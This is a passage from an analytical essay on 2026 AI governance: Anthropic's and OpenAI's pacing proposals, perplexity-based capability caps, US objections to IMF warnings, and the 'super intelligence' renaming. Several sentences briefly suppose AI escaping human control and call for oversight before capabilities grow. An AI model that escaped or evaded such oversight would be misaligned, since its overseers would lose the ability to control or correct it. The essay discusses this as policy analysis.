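Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public days before the June post. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and noted that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing", making its products sound powerful by calling them dangerous. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but pointed out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

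Rules can help a market leader. If testing costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $500 million. A threshold protects small start-ups, but not a challenger that has only just reached the frontier.

Whether a limit on AI progress preserves the leader's advantage depends on its design. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival 80, and each gains 10 points a year. If both are limited to 5 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead indefinitely. If capability is instead capped at 110, the leader stops after one year and the rival catches up two years later. Amodei's proposal to moderate the rate of progress is closer to the first kind of limit, which favors a company that is already ahead.

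Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. He replies that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety, and that in November it postponed training its next model until January to improve security and alignment. A two-month delay is a real sacrifice in this industry, though outsiders can't tell how much of it Anthropic would have needed anyway.

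The content of the proposals is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the company's own account. A firm that only wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for a government power to stop its own training runs. Cynics could answer that supporting a law that may never pass carries little risk. Self-interest is easier to suspect in Amodei's call for stricter controls on chips for China, because the controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They would also make it harder to win China's cooperation on a pause. Amodei argues that democracies need the lead to slow down safely, which could be true even though it is convenient for Anthropic.

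Karpf's question about who should set the pace remains a good one, but it is an objection to Anthropic writing the rules, not to having rules. Amodei largely agrees with that objection. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that didn't go along could endanger everyone.

### Why it keeps building

Amodei uses the phrase "Race to the Top" to explain why Anthropic builds some of the most capable models if it believes AI could escape human control. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can publish safety methods for others to copy, and can attract staff and customers who then push its rivals to match it. He also says that stopping would leave AI development to authoritarian states, but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

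This works only if Anthropic does more to make its rivals careful than to make them faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His evidence that it also makes rivals more careful is mostly his own experience, such as competitors taking an interest in a safety practice after losing recruits over it. He is also more confident than Georgieva, who never said that safeguards would be enough. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it, and calls that the most frustrating thing about his essays.

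The promise to stop also deserves some doubt. Anthropic's earlier safety policy could require a pause when a model reached certain levels of capability, but the company replaced it in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports two of the company's reasons: slowing down alone would let less responsible developers take the lead, and the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements. That incentive would be just as strong under a promise to stop if the company ever decides that AI is too dangerous, because the same people would have to make that decision and would lose a great deal by it.

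Every other developer can give the same reason for continuing, and they end up like the two companies that both skip their safety tests. Anthropic's reply therefore supports the binding rules Clark asked for more strongly than it justifies the company's own choices.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's answer

In June, OpenAI argued for a different approach from Anthropic's pause, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

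Their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If a model gives the correct fragment a one-in-four chance every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

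loss = ln(perplexity)

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Developers could agree not to train models below a chosen loss until they had better ways to monitor AI's behavior.

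The measure is useful because it is a single number, OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considered it a good candidate for such a metric and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Much of a model's capability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards it for good results, and loss doesn't measure this at all. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on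 the capability index Anthropic uses. A cap on pretraining alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Each company also measures loss on its own private code. A developer with repetitive code will get a lower loss than one with unusual code, even if their models are equally good. A company could therefore stay within an agreed limit by testing its model on code that is hard to predict. Outside evaluators could prevent this by running the same secret test at every company, although they would still need other tests for what the models learn later.

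Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier in their essay, whereas Kaplan raises the idea of embedding evaluators in the companies. His argument is stronger on both measurement and verification. But Anthropic and OpenAI now agree publicly that developers should hold back more capable systems until they can oversee them, and OpenAI said its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". Neither company has yet accepted a specific number at which it would have to stop.

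## The American objection and the dispute over the word "AI"

That week, Erin Browne, an undersecretary at the US Treasury, said the IMF was too fixated on risks to the world economy and should give more weight to possible positive shocks such as AI, AsiaOne reports.

Browne's remark probably wasn't a reply to Georgieva's warning, though both appear in the same Reuters story. Reuters gives no date for the remark, and it concerned the IMF's view of the whole world economy, which also covers the war and government debt. Her only comment that Reuters dates is from Thursday 15 October, the day before the panel.

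By then the IMF had already issued warnings about AI that she could object to. In Singapore on 7 October, Georgieva said that if AI earnings fell short, the hyperscalers' debts and foreign holdings of American shares "could turn a disappointment into a far-reaching shock", according to *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (Kurtenbach, 2026). The IMF's reports of 13 October listed a fall in AI shares among their three main dangers.

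Browne and Georgieva could also both be right. Browne wanted more attention to AI's benefits, while Georgieva warned about AI without safeguards. The White House had itself obtained safety promises from six AI companies in September. A few weeks before that, G20 finance ministers met in North Carolina with the United States as chair. They supported investment in AI and stressed the need to manage its risks, according to CADE Project's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards*.

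### What Bessent wants from the IMF

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the broader American position in a written statement to the IMFC on 14 October. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America, reports that he credited the IMF with "getting back to basics" but wanted it to do more on global imbalances. He asked it to examine how far exchange rates and non-market policies cause them, and warned that the IMF would otherwise "risk being sidelined". He also said it should drop less valuable work if it took on new priorities. The summary doesn't mention AI, so it is unclear whether Bessent shares Browne's complaint.

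His idea of the basics would cover only part of what Georgieva said. He approved of the IMF monitoring the financial system with more attention to where the risks are, and its study of circular AI deals does this. Her doubts about society's ethical foundation are much further from the basics.

The Treasury also objected that week to the IMF's call for the United States to reduce its spending. A counselor to Bessent replied that it was "good to remember how messy their forecasts have been", according to International Business Times' *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back* (2026).

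The IMF can't easily ignore such complaints. The United States holds about a sixth of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them on its own. One of those decisions, an increase in quotas that the IMF's governors had approved in 2023, still needed US approval in October, and Bessent said he was still working to get it through Congress. Georgieva still gave her warning two days after his statement.

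### The case for worrying less

Browne's reported argument is only a sentence long, but there is a good case to be made for it.

The IMF has been too gloomy before. In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it forecast 2025 world growth of 2.8%, but the actual figure was 3.5%. In October 2025, Georgieva warned that share prices were approaching the levels of the internet boom, but a year later they were at record highs in many countries.

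AI explains only a little of the 0.7-point error in the 2025 forecast, though. Technology spending added 0.3 percentage points to American growth in the first three quarters of the year. The United States makes up about 15% of the world economy as the IMF measures it, so that comes to roughly 0.05 points of world growth. Asian exports of chips and servers would add something to that, but the tariffs also turned out milder than the ones Trump had announced.

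The IMF's forecasts for 2026 have been more accurate. In January it expected growth of 3.3%. Its October forecast of 3.1% includes a loss of about 0.3 percentage points from the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, so without the war it would have been about 3.4%. As for the warning about shares, a crash with a 15% chance in any one year usually will not happen that year, but it is still worth preparing for.

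People who forecast AI itself have made larger mistakes, mostly by underestimating it, as Browne would expect. By July, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic had passed the revenue that experienced forecasters had expected them to reach by December. But this is weaker support for her argument than it seems, because if AI is more capable than the IMF assumed, it may raise productivity more, but it will also be better at breaking into banks and doing the work of junior analysts. Somebody who thinks the IMF underrates AI should probably raise their estimates of both the gains and the dangers.

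Her best argument is that caution can be expensive. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth every year for a decade, as Georgieva expects, the world ends up about 5% richer. If badly designed safeguards delayed those gains by two years, it would be only about 4% richer, a difference worth more than $1 trillion a year. On the lower of the two published estimates, an AI market correction would reduce world output by 0.4%, so a long delay could do more economic damage than the crash the safeguards were meant to prevent.

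Most of the safeguards in Georgieva's post would not cause a delay like that. Suppose regulators make a bank fund $12 million of a $100 million data center loan with shareholders' money, up from $8 million. If shareholders expect a 12% return and depositors accept 4%, the extra $4 million costs the bank $320,000 a year, or about 0.3% of the loan. A developer with a promising data center would pay that and still build it. A rule that stopped hospitals from using AI until every ministry had approved it would do far more harm. The American argument is therefore strong against slow or clumsy safeguards but weak against bank capital requirements and cyber defenses.

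The IMF is blamed for crises it fails to predict, but not for growth that its warnings discourage. In 2011 its own evaluation office found that it had given few clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. That history may well make the IMF lean toward gloom, but it is also a reason to want it to speak up.

### What the IMF's forecasts already include

Reuters reports no reply from the IMF to Browne, but the IMF's publications that week answer much of her complaint. Its forecast for 2026 already includes the AI boom, and one of its three AI scenarios is hopeful. Georgieva had also been using Browne's own term for months. In August she called the AI boom a positive shock that was in a "tug of war" with the energy shock, Xinhua reports. International Business Times' *The AI Boom is Fueling the Global Economy* (2026) puts the boom before the IMF's warning of "a bumpy road ahead" in its headline.

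The remaining disagreement is about likelihoods. Suppose the staff forecast growth of 3.1%, with a 20% chance that it comes in one point lower and a 10% chance that it comes in one point higher. The average outcome is then 3.0%, so the risks lean toward lower growth. Browne could accept every one of the IMF's scenarios and still think the higher outcome is also 20% likely, which would bring the average back to 3.1%. These percentages are invented, because the IMF didn't say how likely its scenarios were. Until it does, neither side can show that the other is wrong about the balance of risks.

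### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September, the day the companies signed the White House accord, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, so American laws on AI still cover the same systems.

Browne told Reuters on the Thursday that the United States was talking to other IMF shareholders in Bangkok about using the new name in the IMFC's statement.

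German Finance Minister Lars Klingbeil said, "I will continue to call it artificial intelligence." Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England told a meeting of bankers that he wasn't sure whether they were still supposed to talk about AI. He said he had recently called it "the artist formerly known as AI", a joke about the musician Prince, who once replaced his name with a symbol. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Georgieva that she pronounced it AI but that "in the US we now pronounce it SI". He probably said this during their public conversation, which the IMF's *Schedule* lists for Friday morning.

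The name matters, although the joking was understandable. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than people at almost everything, which is presumably what Clark meant when he said on the panel that he works on it. The American government's term "super intelligence" also covers spam filters. OpenAI's leaders wrote in November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They meant a possible future machine, but under the government's definition they would have been offering to give up products they already sell.

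The IMF's own research would also become harder to understand. Its estimate that 40% of jobs are exposed to AI relies on a 2021 index of fairly ordinary abilities, such as recognizing images and understanding text. A finance minister who read that 40% of jobs were "exposed to super intelligence" would misunderstand what the IMF had measured.

The statement of 17 October used neither name. It referred to "advanced intelligence technologies", whose first two words also abbreviate to AI, and Lawder notes that it contained no reference to artificial intelligence. The IMFC works by consensus, so any determined member could probably have kept a name out, though Reuters doesn't explain how the members settled on the final wording.

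### What the committee agreed about risk

The statement warned that the uncertain impact of these technologies, along with rising bond yields in the major economies, "could amplify macro-financial vulnerabilities", meaning existing weaknesses in the financial system and the wider economy. It also listed "rapid technological change" among the trends that make policy choices harder.

Georgieva's warning the day before was much broader. She talked about people under the wheels of a racing car and whether society had the ethics it needed, while the committee's sentence on vulnerabilities is about economies and finance. She also compared AI's risks with its opportunities. The committee mentioned risks and a boost to investment and trade, but it didn't say which might turn out larger, so its warning would be true even if AI did far more good than harm.

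None of the passages Lawder quotes calls for safeguards on AI. Earlier statements came closer to doing so. In October 2025, members promised to strengthen their "surveillance of systemic risks stemming from AI", as well as from digital assets and financial firms other than banks (IMF, 2025). (Surveillance is the IMF's word for monitoring economies.) They repeated the promise almost word for word in their April 2026 statement, also published by the IMF. The matching sentence in the October 2026 statement left the promise out.

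Finance ministers may have dropped their promise of closer monitoring partly because of American pressure. The drafting group, which couldn't agree on the word "AI", may also have found it easier to cut the clause than to argue about it. The practical effect is probably small, since IMF staff had just published a long analysis of AI's financial risks and will presumably keep watching them. But closer monitoring is about the mildest safeguard possible, and the ministers abandoned it the day after Georgieva asked for more.

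The United States did accept some language about risk. The committee's chair, Mohammed Al Jadaan, said all members had agreed to the text (Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski, 2026, *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official*). Agreement was hard to reach at a meeting where nearly half the delegates walked out while Russia's finance minister was speaking. Al Jadaan named the rapid development of AI among the world economy's challenges and said there was "no room for complacency", a phrase Georgieva had used about the outlook in August.

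### Other responses

In Reuters' story on the panel, only Clark answers Georgieva directly, and he thought she had been too mild. The story also includes Rodrik's remark about two possible crises, but he made it in Berlin the week before, so he wasn't responding to her warning. Protesters gathered in Bangkok during the meetings, but AP reported that the protests were about inequality and other frustrations.

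The Thai hosts were more concerned with who gets the technology. Their "Bangkok Dialogue Notes" say that leading firms may get new technologies sooner than small and medium-sized ones, and that some communities still lack the tools to benefit from them, according to Xinhua. In August, Georgieva raised a similar concern about countries, calling the risk of falling behind on AI "most profound" in developing economies.

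Poorer countries can lose from the AI boom even if they never adopt the technology. According to Kurtenbach, Georgieva said in Singapore that AI was passing most countries by while its demand for energy pushed up the prices of fuel, fertilizer and food. For a country that has to import all three, Browne's positive shock may mainly mean higher import costs. More optimistic IMF forecasts wouldn't help it pay those costs, and neither would most of the safeguards Georgieva discussed with Clark.
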